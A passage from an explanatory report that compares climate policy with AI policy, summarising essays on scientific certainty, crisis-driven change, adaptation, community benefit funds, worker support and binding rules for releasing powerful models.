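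Ojanen compares climate and AI on eight attributes: scientific certainty, geographical spread, timing, linearity, path dependence, accountability, the capacity to address the problem, and cost. He finds a clearer conflict between generations over climate than over AI, whose dangers today's voters may live to see. This is a reason to think that climate might still be the harder long-term problem. Institutions can also move quickly when they have to. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years after scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer, although having substitutes for the ozone-depleting gases made this easier.

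Shared science has also achieved less than its defenders hoped. According to *Notes from the other existential risk*, climate campaigners spent years improving their graphs because they believed facts would persuade people. They also overestimated what a crisis could do. Neither Hurricane Sandy in 2012 nor Pakistan's floods in 2022 led to a response proportionate to the problem. The essay adopts the social philosopher Roman Krznaric's view that rapid change requires a crisis, a disruptive movement and ready ideas at the same time. After the attack on Hugging Face, AI policy had a crisis and plenty of ideas, but no broad movement.

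Some lessons from climate policy apply to AI even without decades to act or a settled science. *Notes from the other existential risk* recommends preparing society to absorb harm as well as trying to prevent it, because climate campaigners lost years by treating adaptation as surrender. It also warns against treating one threshold as a cliff edge. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C of warming, campaigners who had relied on that number had to explain that the fight was not over. A single date for AGI's arrival could mislead people in the same way.

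The *Resources* essay draws more practical lessons from the energy industry:

- Communities are more willing to accept large projects that benefit them. A solar project in Indiana that met strong opposition now pays millions of dollars in property taxes and land leases. Local opposition has halted or delayed roughly $156 billion of data centre investment in the United States.
- Governments can save part of an industry's profits for the public. Alaska and Norway did this with oil revenue, and the US government could put the proceeds of a tax on AI tokens into a similar permanent fund.
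- Workers need help before they lose their jobs, through measures such as wage insurance, wider health coverage and training for growing industries.

These measures would be useful even if AI never causes a catastrophe, but none of them would do much to prevent one. The essay calls on Congress to prevent a catastrophe by setting binding rules on how companies release powerful models. It also acknowledges that American climate policy is a poor precedent, because economists have recommended a carbon price for decades and the federal government still doesn't have one.
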